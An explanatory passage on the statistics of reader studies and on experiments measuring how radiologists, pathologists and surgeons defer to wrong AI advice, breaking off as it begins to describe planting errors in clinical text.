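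In a study by Soh and colleagues, ten expert readers each reread up to 200 mammograms that they had reported in practice. Their overall scores tended to be higher in the test than in the clinic, possibly because they found more cancers, though the change in sensitivity was not statistically significant. Two earlier studies had found that clinicians did better in the clinic. Soh and colleagues suggest this was because those clinicians had computer aids or extra images there that the test lacked.

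Soh and colleagues' choice of cases could also explain some of the difference. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten the reader had missed, which sets clinical sensitivity on these cases at about 50%. A reader who normally finds well over half of cancers would probably do better on a second attempt, wherever it took place.

Test results also don't reliably identify good readers. Miglioretti and colleagues describe an earlier study of 27 US radiologists by Rutter and Taplin. Specificity in the test correlated moderately with specificity in the clinic (0.41), but there was no evidence of a correlation for sensitivity. Another study found correlations of 0.30 to 0.57 between several clinical and test measures. A hospital that used a test to pick its most reliable reviewers would therefore often pick the wrong ones.

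Moving a study to the laboratory may change the difference between two conditions as well as their absolute scores. An earlier clinical trial had found digital mammography much better than film for women with dense breasts, with AUCs of 0.78 and 0.68. Gallas reports that VIPER, a controlled study in which readers interpreted images from that trial, found no difference in AUC. The laboratory setting may have removed a real advantage, or the trial may have overstated it.

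None of these comparisons measured how readers respond to wrong AI advice. If people check more carefully when they know they are being tested, a reader study will overestimate the catch rate in ordinary work. But the radiologists in Gur and colleagues' study did worse in the laboratory, so a reader study could also underestimate it.

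## How many reviewers and how many AI errors a study needs

When ten reviewers judge the same 100 wrong AI outputs, their thousand judgements carry much less information than a thousand independent ones, because they come from only ten people and 100 errors. Most reviewers will miss a subtle error, so the tenth miss adds little information to the first. A careless reviewer is more likely to miss each of the 100 errors. *AI-Based Myocardial Segmentation and Attenuation Mapping Improved Detection of Myocardial Ischemia*, a test of software that colours heart scans, has 1,428 readings, but they come from only six readers who each read 119 cases twice. Treating such readings as independent would give far too small a margin of error.

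### The variance of a difference between two conditions

Many reader studies use a model that the statisticians Obuchowski and Rockette proposed in 1995. It starts from one score per reader in each condition. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, apply it to scores such as the AUC or sensitivity, and it works equally well for accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong. If J readers all read the same cases in both conditions, the variance of the average difference is:

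(2/J) × [σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (J − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

Hillis and Schartz illustrate the model with data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on MRI scans of 114 patients, shown in two display formats. The last column shows their estimates for the AUC.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(TR) | How much the true effect of the condition differs from reader to reader | 0.00020 |
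| σ²(ε) | How much one reader's score in one condition would vary with a new sample of cases or on another day | 0.00080 |
| Cov1 | The part of that chance variation that one reader's scores in the two conditions share | 0.00035 |
| Cov2 | The part that two readers in the same condition share | 0.00034 |
| Cov3 | The part that two readers in different conditions share | 0.00024 |

Differences in general skill do not appear in the formula because each reader is compared with themselves. Cov1 has a minus sign because an unusually hard set of cases lowers a reader's score in both conditions, and subtracting one score from the other removes the shared part. Cov2 − Cov3 is the chance effect of case selection that all readers share in one condition but not in the other, such as when the set happens to contain several AI errors that every reader misses.

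With five readers, the formula gives a variance of 0.00043 and a standard error (its square root) of 0.021. Adding readers shrinks the variance, but only down to 2 × (Cov2 − Cov3), so even an unlimited number of readers would leave a standard error of 0.014 with these patients. Adding cases shrinks everything except σ²(TR). In a simulation, *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* doubled the number of cases, which halved σ²(ε) and left σ²(TR) unchanged.

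Hillis and Schartz use these estimates to plan a new study with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC difference of 0.05. Eight readers would need 134 cases, six would need 170, and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 cases would be too few. If the conclusions had to apply only to the five readers in the study, 126 cases would be enough, but a hospital with other readers could not rely on the result. Eight readers who read all 134 cases in both conditions would make 2,144 readings. With different readers in each condition, the same power would require 20 readers and 2,700 readings.

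Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. The studies covered by the systematic review *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve* had a median of six readers.

### A simpler form for the catch rate

A catch rate comes from only one condition, so its variance has a simpler form:

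σ²(reviewer)/J + σ²(case)/K + σ²(rest)/(JK)

J is again the number of reviewers. K is the number of cases with AI errors, since correct outputs contain nothing to catch. A test set of 1,000 cases in which 12 cases have AI errors has a K of 12.

Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors on average, and the three variance components are 0.0225, 0.0625 and 0.155. The first means reviewers' true catch rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The second means the share of reviewers who would catch a given error has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. The third covers everything else, such as a reviewer's tendency to miss a particular kind of error, or a lapse of attention. The three add up to 0.24, the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome with a 40% chance of success.

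| Reviewers | AI errors | Reviewer part | Case part | Rest | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 0.00225 | 0.00521 | 0.00129 | ±18 points |
| 30 | 12 | 0.00075 | 0.00521 | 0.00043 | ±16 points |
| 10 | 48 | 0.00225 | 0.00130 | 0.00032 | ±12 points |

The margin is 1.96 standard errors, and an exact analysis would use a slightly larger multiplier when there are few reviewers. Tripling the reviewers narrows the margin by only about 3 points because all 30 people see the same 12 errors. Quadrupling the errors narrows it by about 6 points. The larger number of responses to errors in the last study (480, against 360 in the second) does not explain the difference, because 10 reviewers with 36 errors would also give 360 responses, with a margin of ±13 points.

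For a fixed number of responses, the best ratio of errors to reviewers is σ²(case)/σ²(reviewer), which is about 2.8 here. If reviewers differed more than errors do, adding reviewers would help more than adding errors.

With ten reviewers and 100 errors, the thousand judgements from the start of this section give a margin of ±11 points. A formula that assumes the judgements are independent would give ±3. The thousand judgements give about as much precision as 79 independent ones.

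A study can be large enough for its own purpose but far too small to measure deference. *Impact of e-ASPECTS software on the performance of physicians* tested an AI aid for stroke scans and calculated that 54 patients and ten readers would give 80% power to detect an AUC difference of 0.095. If an AI were wrong on five of 54 cases, the components above would give a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points for the catch rate.

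The components should preferably come from a pilot study. *QICOM* (2026), which describes software for image quality studies, proposes a feasibility study with eight readers, 24 cases and four hidden repeats. It warns that these are planning numbers and that researchers need a pilot before they can calculate the size of a confirmatory study. Without hidden repeats, researchers can't tell a reader's ordinary inconsistency from a stable blind spot.

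### Enrichment and how to undo it

If the AI errs on 2% of cases in ordinary work, a study needs about 5,000 cases to include 100 errors. At three minutes a case, ten reviewers who each read every case would spend a total of 2,500 hours. Studies of medical screening have the same problem because disease is rare. The clinical trial that supplied the images for VIPER enrolled 49,528 women, and the 19,897 with dense breasts had only 165 cancers.

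Enrichment raises the share of wrong outputs in the sample, so each reviewer can read fewer cases. Investigators could take all 100 wrong outputs from an archive of 5,000 and add a random 400 of the 4,900 correct ones. Each reviewer then reads 500 cases instead of 5,000, and the margin of error for the catch rate stays the same because the sample still contains all 100 errors. The false rejection rate becomes less precise, but 400 correct cases are usually enough to estimate it. The investigators still need a reference standard for all 5,000 cases to find the errors, unless they plant the errors themselves.

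Enriching a study with cancer cases can reduce the number of readings it needs. In *Impact of Prevalence and Case Distribution in Lab-based Diagnostic Imaging Studies*, Gallas, Chen and colleagues report five VIPER reader studies with different shares of cancers. The study with 10.6% cancers used 6,911 readings and had a standard error of 0.024 for the AUC difference. A study with 45.6% cancers had almost the same standard error, 0.025, with 2,390 readings. The original trial's standard error for women with dense breasts was 0.035, from 39,794 readings, although it used different statistical methods.

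Any figure that combines wrong and correct outputs has to be weighted to match the working error rate. In the example, each correct output in the test represents 4,900/400 = 12.25 correct outputs in the archive, while each wrong output counts once. Suppose reviewers catch 40 of the 100 errors and reject 20 of the 400 correct outputs.

| | In the test | Weighted to a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 40 | 40 |
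| Correct outputs rejected | 20 | 245 |
| Overall accuracy | 84% | 93.9% |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 67% | 14% |

The catch rate is 40% in both columns, but a manager who read only the first column would expect two in three rejections to be justified. The real figure is about one in seven.

The catch rate may also need to be weighted by kind of error. Suppose half the errors in a test are omissions, of which reviewers catch 20%, and half are false findings, of which they catch 60%. The unweighted catch rate is 40%. If 80% of errors in ordinary work are omissions, the catch rate there will be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60% = 28%. Weighting reduces precision because the result depends more heavily on the omissions. In a test with 24 errors of each kind, the 48 weighted errors would give about as much precision as 35 unweighted ones.

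If people review differently when errors are common, weighting the results cannot correct for it. This happened in VIPER, where readers recalled more patients as the share of cancers rose.

### Why dividing readers into groups can help

A split-plot study, in which each group of readers has its own cases, can give a more precise result for the same amount of reading, because several readings of one case give partly the same information. *Modeling and Simulating Reader Studies to Support the Evaluation of Image-Based Algorithms* (Gallas, 2020) describes the advantage as avoiding diminishing returns.

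If the ten reviewers all judge the same 12 errors, the margin is ±18 points. If they split into two groups of five and each group judges a different 12, the study covers 24 errors, which halves the part of the variance that comes from the cases. The margin falls to ±15 points, although each reviewer still judges only 12 errors. With five pairs, each judging its own 12 errors, the margin would fall to ±13 points.

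A split-plot design needs more cases with a reference standard than a fully crossed one. Chen, Gong and Gallas (2018), in *Paired split-plot designs of multireader multicase studies*, prove the gain in precision mathematically and weigh the cost of reading against the cost of verified cases. If verification is expensive, as with biopsies, a fully crossed study may still be cheaper. Planted errors make splitting more attractive because investigators already know where the errors are.

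Gallas and colleagues say that VIPER's split-plot design let them run five studies for the cost of two fully crossed ones without losing precision. They had planned for a standard error below 0.03, and all five studies had standard errors below 0.026.

Splitting cases among reviewers can leave too few reviewers per case or too few cases per reviewer. Gallas's rules of thumb are at least three readers per case, to estimate how much readers differ, and at least 20 cases of each class per reader, to estimate each reader's performance. For assisted review, the second rule would mean at least 20 wrong and 20 correct outputs per reviewer. The five pairs above would break both rules. *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, which tested an AI aid for prostate MRI, divided 480 cases among 16 readers, with only one reader per case. Such a study can't show whether a low score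 reflects a weak reader or hard cases.

### Software and models for yes-or-no outcomes

FDA's *iMRMC* is a free program that does these calculations. It takes a table of who read which case, in which condition, and with what result, then estimates the variance components and reports a confidence interval and a p-value. To plan a new study, the user changes the numbers of readers and cases and sees how the expected precision changes. In Gallas's example, 21 clinicians read the same 20 cervical images, and the results served as a pilot for calculating how many more cases would halve the variance. Only four of the 20 patients had disease, so the 420 readings contained little information about missed disease.

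The program also accepts split-plot designs, missing readings and yes-or-no outcomes, so an analyst can enter only the cases where the AI was wrong and score each response as caught or missed. The FDA warns that the program can produce negative variance estimates from small data sets, a real risk with a dozen AI errors. Investigators without pilot data can practise on *viperData*, which contains every VIPER reading, though variance components from mammography may differ from those in other work.

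Another option is a mixed model, a regression that includes random effects for reviewers and cases. For a yes-or-no outcome it usually takes this form:

log-odds of catching the error = average + effect of condition + reviewer + case + interactions

Song, Xu and Xiong compare this model with five other methods in *Evaluating MRMC Studies with Binary Endpoints*. Unlike some of the others, it cannot produce a catch rate below 0% or above 100%. But the fitting procedure may fail, and the results are easy to misread. Many analysts convert the average log-odds straight into a percentage, which gives the catch rate for a typical reviewer on a typical error. To get the average catch rate over all reviewers and errors, they have to average over the random effects. If the typical rate is 20% and the combined random effects have a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale, the average rate is 30%.

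The bootstrap repeatedly redraws reviewers and cases from the data. It avoids such a model but is unreliable with few reviewers or few cases. Song and colleagues note that it also fails when the observed rate is close to 0 or 100%. If nobody caught any errors, every redrawn data set will show a catch rate of 0%, and the result will seem certain.

### Several errors in one document

An AI-written report or block of code can contain several errors. Counting each error as an independent case overstates the amount of evidence, because the errors share an author, a subject and a level of difficulty, and a reviewer who skims the document may miss them all.

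A standard approximation divides the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per document and ρ is the correlation in difficulty between errors in the same document. With 48 errors in 12 documents and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the case part of the variance is what about 19 independent errors would give. With ten reviewers, the margin of error is then ±15 points instead of ±12, and it is wider still if a reviewer's lapses affect whole documents.

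The simplest solution is to plant one error per document, which also prevents finding one error from alerting the reviewer to others. Where that is unrealistic, the analyst can add a document effect to the mixed model or resample whole documents in the bootstrap. In 2020, Gallas wrote that FDA researchers were still developing methods to handle the problem of several regions within one case.

### Showing that a loss is small

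Suppose a small study finds that reviewers are right on 52% of the cases the AI gets wrong when they work unaided, and on 40% when they see its answers. The loss is 12 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a gain of 8 to a loss of 32. A company might report that it found no statistically significant effect of wrong advice, even though a loss of 32 points is as compatible with the data as a gain of 8. If the true loss were 12 points, a study of this size would fail to detect it almost four times in five.

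Hillis and Schartz advise researchers to report the confidence interval instead of just stating whether a result was significant. In their MRI example, the AUC difference was 0.044, with an interval from just below 0 to 0.088. If a difference of 0.08 would matter to patients, that study can neither confirm nor rule out an important difference.

A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Before the study, the investigators choose a margin M, the smallest loss that they would consider unacceptable. With a margin of 10 points, the hypotheses are:

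- Null hypothesis: on cases the AI gets wrong, unaided accuracy exceeds aided accuracy by 10 points or more.
- Alternative hypothesis: it exceeds it by less than 10 points, or not at all.

For yes-or-no cases, aided accuracy here is the catch rate. The investigators calculate a 95% confidence interval for the loss and claim non-inferiority only if the whole interval is below 10 points. A study can therefore show non-inferiority even when the loss is statistically significant, or fail to show it when the loss is not significant.

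| Loss in points | 95% interval | Significant loss? | Non-inferior at 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | −8 to 32 | No | Not shown |
| 2 | −5 to 9 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 1 to 9 | Yes | Yes |
| 15 | 8 to 22 | Yes | Not shown |

If the true loss is zero, a study needs a standard error of about 10/2.8 = 3.6 points to have an 80% chance of passing. The number of reviewers and errors this takes depends on the variance components of the difference between aided and unaided accuracy. Suppose these are 0.01 for reviewers, 0.04 for cases and 0.30 for the rest. A study with 20 reviewers would then need about 71 errors, and one with 10 reviewers would need about 250. With seven reviewers, no number of errors would be enough.

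Showing that a loss is within the margin is much harder when the true loss is above zero. If the true loss is 5 points and the margin is 10, only half the margin is left, so the standard error must halve, which means cutting the variance to a quarter. *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026) faced this problem when testing whether a computer model could stand in for human readers. Its pilot suggested a difference of 0.053 in the proportion correct, against a margin of 0.1. The researchers chose 640 cases for each type of test, divided among four readers.

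The choice of non-inferiority margin matters as much as the statistics, because a margin of 30 points would let a company call a very harmful system non-inferior. The test is also easier to pass when reviewers do badly without the AI. If they catch 15% of the AI's errors and would get only 15% of those same cases right unaided, the system passes, although most errors still get through. An organisation that relies on reviewers for safety can add an absolute requirement, for example that the lower end of the interval for the catch rate be above 70%. In a study with a margin of error of ±12 points, reviewers would have to catch more than 82% of the errors to meet it.

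## Experiments with planted wrong advice in medical images

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram had a suggested category that seemed to come from an AI system, but the investigators had planted it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

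According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, several studies had found that computer-aided detection, an older kind of software that marks suspicious spots, could make radiologists perform worse. Nobody had yet tested AI-based systems for this effect.

| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
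| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The drop from 80% to 20% compares wrong advice with right advice, not with no advice, because radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram. It therefore doesn't isolate the harm done by wrong advice. The 60-point gap is the effect of right advice minus the effect of wrong advice, and many combinations would produce it. If inexperienced radiologists would have rated 70% of the mammograms correctly on their own, right advice raised their accuracy by 10 points and wrong advice lowered it by 50. If they would have rated 35% correctly, the gain was 45 points and the loss was 15. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder than the other 28.

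In the experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating after most of the wrong suggestions. This matters to an organisation that relies on reviewers to stop errors, whether or not the advice caused the wrong ratings. But measuring how many it caused would require ratings made without the advice.

### Ten screening readers and the cancers the AI missed

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the UK's National Health Service (NHS) breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later, they read the same 60 with Lunit, a commercial AI product that gave each suspicious region a score from 0 to 100 and marked those that scored 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes in both rounds. The full study appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

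The AI's errors were real, not planted, but the investigators chose the cases so that errors would be common. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 women without cancer. It was right on the other 32, marking 26 cancers and leaving six healthy cases unmarked. The reference standard was pathology or three years of follow-up.

| Median reader's result | Without AI | With AI | Change |
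|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity on the 14 cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% | −32 points |
| Specificity on the 14 healthy cases the AI marked | 21% | 39% | +18 points |

In whole cases, the median reader found ten of the 14 cancers alone and between five and six with the AI.

This study measures the effect of wrong advice, because the same people read the same images with and without the AI. The washout period between readings was longer than the FDA's recommended minimum. Everyone read unaided first, so the AI couldn't influence the baseline, but any other change between the rounds could be mistaken for an effect of the AI. Practice probably doesn't explain the result, since it would normally help readers find more cancers.

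A general drop in readers' willingness to recall patients is harder to rule out. In the second round, readers recalled 39% of the women whose cancer the AI had missed, down from 71%, and 61% of the healthy women with marks, down from 79%. If readers had become more reluctant to recall anyone, both rates would have fallen, and part of the 32-point drop would be unrelated to what the AI had missed. The 26 cancers that the AI marked can help test this, because general reluctance would lower sensitivity on those cancers too, while deference to the AI would raise it.

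It seems odd that readers improved on false alarms, where the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that many of the AI's marks were only weak evidence of cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a healthy mammogram with three AI marks, two with a score of 35 out of 100 and one with a score of 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked a suspicious area on it when working alone, but only two did with the AI. A reader who took a score of 35 at face value could reasonably have decided that the area was harmless. That reader would be following the AI's low score, but the analysis counts this as rejecting an AI error.

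Pooling all 28 errors would have averaged the −32 and the +18 into a loss of roughly 7 points, hiding the fact that readers let through far more missed cancers.

Taib and colleagues conclude that companies should tune their products to miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. The obvious way to do this is to lower the threshold for marking a region, but that produces more marks, which the researchers warn against. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms without marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more, so extra marks could use up much of the time that AI is supposed to save.

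### What the eye-tracking shows

To catch a cancer that the AI missed, a reader has to look at the right place, notice something abnormal, judge it suspicious, and recall the patient even though the AI marked nothing there. Accuracy figures cannot show which of these steps failed. Eye-tracking can help because it records each fixation, a pause of the eye on one spot.

On the cancers the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it (p = 0.03). In Hall (2026), *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues attribute the undetected cancers to "reduced search effort and fewer pauses". This explanation would place the failure at the first step, with readers searching less and never forming a suspicion, rather than abandoning one because the AI disagreed. If it is right, a warning that appears whenever a reader disagrees with the AI would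 not help these patients.

The evidence for this is thin, though. Over a 25-second reading, the difference amounts to less than one fixation, yet readers found only about half as many cancers. A fixation rate also does not show whether the reader ever looked at the tumour. Analysts would have to examine each missed cancer to distinguish a failed search, where the reader's gaze never reached the tumour, from a wrong judgement, where the reader looked at it for, say, a full second but did not report it.

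On the healthy cases that the AI marked, the average fixation was slightly shorter with the AI (0.54 seconds) than without it (0.56 seconds). AuntMinnie gives this result for the missed cancers, but the researchers' abstract gives it for the false alarms. Taib and colleagues interpret the shorter fixations as a quicker and more superficial look at the marks. Specificity rose on these cases, so a quick look was often enough.

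Gaze did not change on the cases where the AI was right, which counts against practice as an explanation, since practice should affect every case. But readers can't tell from the absence of marks whether the AI has missed a cancer or correctly found nothing. If the absence makes them search less, they should also search less on healthy cases that the AI leaves unmarked. The study had only six of those, too few to show whether they did.

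An earlier eye-tracking study by Gommers and colleagues found a similar pattern. Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without another AI product. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that, with the AI, the radiologists spent more time on the areas it had marked and less on the rest of the breast. Hall (2025) reports that their AUC was 4% higher with the AI, while sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ. This shift of attention helps when the AI marks the right place, but it takes time away from a cancer that is somewhere else.

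### Pathologists who estimated first

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) counted how often participants switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one after seeing an AI prediction. The 28 participants, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Two weeks later, the participants estimated again, this time with predictions from a working AI system. The predictions were very accurate on about half of the images and substantially wrong on the rest. In each round, participants faced a ten-second countdown on half of the images.

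The AI made estimates more accurate on average. The mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The researchers also counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level that one common form of DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, the participant switched to the AI's side of 25%. These switches introduced more mistakes than they corrected, 38 compared with 29. The paper reports the 38 new mistakes, 7% of the aided estimates, as its rate of automation bias.

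A regression suggests that many of the switches happened because people moved partway toward the AI's prediction. In predicting the final estimate, the person's first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's prediction had a weight of 0.44. A pathologist who first estimates 20% and then sees a prediction of 40% would therefore end up near 30%, which is on the other side of the line, without ever accepting the AI's answer. The AI's prediction had less weight when it was worse than the person's first estimate, but it still had some influence.

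Both results probably overstate the AI's influence. Some estimates near 25% would have crossed that threshold through ordinary inconsistency even without the AI, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how many. In the regression, the final estimate would tend to agree with the AI's prediction to some extent even if the pathologist ignored it, because the prediction and a second look at the image both provide new information about the true percentage.

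There were 19 correct-to-wrong switches with the countdown and 19 without it. After those switches, the estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it, and Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But with only 19 estimates in each group and standard deviations of about 20 points, that difference could easily be due to chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when they were rushed. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its prediction), their average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally feel time pressure because of the number of specimens waiting, not because of a countdown on each one.

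### Why 7% and 61% are not comparable

The surgeons in another 2026 experiment seem far more deferential to AI. Morais and colleagues, writing in *Surgical Endoscopy*, used 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder operations and showed 19 surgeons mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut. According to STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), the surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (61%) and 77% of the correct ones.

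But the two experiments counted different things and divided them by different totals.

| | Pathology | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| What was counted | Correct first estimates that became wrong after wrong advice | Every acceptance of wrong advice |
| Out of | All aided estimates, including those with right advice | Only decisions with wrong advice |
| Result | 38 of 560 (7%) | 43 of 71 (61%) |

The example reviewers from the section on measures made 55 correct-to-wrong switches in 1,000 cases, which is 5.5% by the pathologists' formula. In the same set of decisions, they accepted 75 of the AI's 100 errors, which is 75% by the surgeons' formula.

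To see what 7% might mean for the pathologists, suppose that the AI was on the wrong side of the 25% line for four of the 20 images. The 28 pathologists would then have received wrong advice 112 times. If their first estimates had been correct in 80 of those cases, they would have abandoned 38 of the 80, or nearly half.

The rate given by the pathologists' formula also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If the AI made twice as many errors and people responded to each error as before, the rate would double. Rosbach and colleagues note that their rate is similar to the 6% to 11% found in a review of older decision-support systems, and they take this as a sign that automation bias is much the same across medical settings. That conclusion follows only if the systems were wrong about equally often and clinicians were about equally likely to be right before they saw the advice.

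A surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay might have chosen the same line without it, so the 61% acceptance rate for wrong overlays does not show that the overlays caused the mistakes. That rate is also based on an average of fewer than four wrong overlays per surgeon. The surgeons' published overall accuracy of 65.4% fits a total of about 231 decisions, about 160 of them on correct overlays. Someone who accepted every overlay would have been right 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons. The surgeons rejected 39% of wrong overlays and 23% of correct ones, which gives a d′ (a measure of discrimination) of about 0.5, so they were not much better than chance at telling the two apart.

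Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists planted wrong advice in a study published in *European Radiology*. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong advice in 65 of 180 cases (36%) when they saw the AI's answer first. When they saw it after their own reading, they changed a correct answer to match it in 61 of 180 cases (34%). Heatmaps that highlighted parts of the image cut both rates by about half. These rates, like the surgeons', are shares of cases with wrong advice, so the radiologists' 36% and the surgeons' 61% are comparable in that respect.

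### Objections to these experiments

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses. It concludes that studies so far have not established how large the harm from relying on AI is or how long it lasts.

Small samples are part of the problem. Taib and colleagues had ten readers and 14 missed cancers, so each cancer changes a reader's sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The drop in sensitivity had a p-value of 0.002. With ten readers, an exact version of their test gives that value only when all ten change in the same direction, so every reader seems to have found fewer of these cancers with the AI. But the test treats the 14 cancers as fixed, and another 14 might have been easier or harder to find without help.

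Some of these experiments did not use real AI systems. Dratsch and colleagues invented their suggestions, and the surgeons saw mock overlays. Invented mistakes may be more obvious than real ones, or more plausible. However, the mammography study by Taib and colleagues and the pathology study both used working systems and still found that people gave up correct answers, so the effect does not depend on invented errors.

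All of these systems were wrong far more often than a hospital would accept. The AI erred on 12 of the last 40 mammograms in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, and on 28 of 60 in the one by Taib and colleagues. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* indicates the error rate in ordinary screening. It tested a different AI, Google's, on 115,973 NHS mammograms with 39 months of follow-up. Its results imply about eight missed cancers and 56 false alarms per 1,000 women, an error rate of about 6%.

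Readers who notice the AI failing repeatedly should start to distrust it, in which case these experiments understate how much people defer to AI in ordinary work. But in the heart-sound trial by Schlicker and colleagues, only 12.5% of physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, according to *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026). A test set full of cancers may also make readers more alert than they would be in a clinic, a possibility that *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* raises about its own data. The paper argues that enrichment distorts absolute rates but leaves randomised comparisons within the same readers valid. This argument applies only partly to the study by Taib and colleagues, which compared readers with themselves but did not randomise the order.

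None of the decisions in these experiments affected a patient, and readers had less information than usual. The pathologists had no clinical background on the cases, and Rosbach and colleagues accept that the pathologists may have taken less care than they do at work. NHS screening also has a second reader, who might find a cancer that the first missed, though this protection would be weaker if both readers saw the same AI output.

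AI can improve screening overall even if readers miss more of the cancers it fails to mark, as these experiments suggest. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, which randomised about 106,000 Swedish women. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000, and there was no sign that more cancers surfaced between screening rounds. Suppose an AI marks 80% of cancers, and readers lose 32 points of sensitivity on the 20% it misses. If they gain at least 8 points on the cancers it marks, screening will find at least as many cancers overall, but women whose cancers the AI missed will be worse off than without it.

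### Does experience protect reviewers?

Experienced readers usually accept less wrong advice. In the study by Pesapane and colleagues, junior radiologists accepted wrong advice 41.7% of the time when the AI's answer came first, compared with 30.0% for the most experienced. Among the pathologists, movement towards the AI fell by 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1 for each step up in experience. The total difference between those with less than five years' experience and those with more than 15 was 0.18, though the least experienced group had only two participants. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, very experienced radiologists gave the right rating despite wrong advice more than twice as often as inexperienced ones.

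This pattern may arise because experienced people are more sceptical of the AI, or because they know more. Dratsch and colleagues' data cannot distinguish between these explanations. All three groups scored about 80% with right advice, which may mean that good suggestions lifted the inexperienced radiologists to the level of the experts. The 26-point gap with wrong advice could then be the ordinary gap in skill between the groups. The pathology result is ambiguous in a different way, because it counts movement towards both right and wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues note that experienced pathologists who rely less on the AI may also ignore it when it is right.

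Other studies fit this pattern less well. The double-reading study found no strong difference in how the AI affected more and less experienced readers. In *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery*, surgeons watched recordings of operations with or without AI overlays. Those without a specialist certificate recognised more injuries with the overlays. Certified surgeons recognised fewer (70.4% with overlays, 84.6% without), but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's speculative explanation is that overlays may sometimes distract experienced surgeons or disrupt their usual search.

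Any protection from experience is far from complete. The ten readers who missed so many cancers in the study by Taib and colleagues had a median of 14 years in the job, although they had little experience with AI. More practice with AI might not help. In an editorial on the study, which Hall quotes, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced colleagues who are used to an AI that works well may overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Clauser advises each hospital to regularly test its AI on a separate set of cases that represents its own patients.

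## Experiments with planted errors in clinical text

A doctor reviewing an AI-written summary of a consultation has dozens of claims to check, such as the dose of each drug and which knee hurts, whereas a radiologist reviewing an AI's mark on a scan has one thing to accept or reject. Suppose a one-page summary makes 30 factual claims, one of which is false, and comparing each claim with the patient's record takes ten seconds, so a full check takes five minutes. A doctor with one minute can check six claims, and if the error isn't apparent from the text alone, the chance that the false claim is among them is 6 in 30, or 20%. So a low catch rate may only mean that reviewers never checked the false claim.

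Reviewers therefore have to decide what to check. If ten of the 30 claims could hurt the patient if wrong, and the doctor checks six of those ten, the catch rate is 60% for dangerous errors and zero for the rest. The overall catch rate is still 20%, but this is a much better use of the minute.

Omissions are harder to catch, because the summary contains no claim to check. To notice that a penicillin allergy is missing, the doctor has to start from the record and decide which facts the summary should include. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking, gives this as the reason omissions may be particularly difficult to identify.

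### Making, grading and scoring an error

To plant an error, investigators can take a document they have verified and change one claim, such as "twice daily" to "once daily". They also have to read the rest of the document, since a later mention of the evening dose would expose the change. Some participants get the altered version and others get the original.

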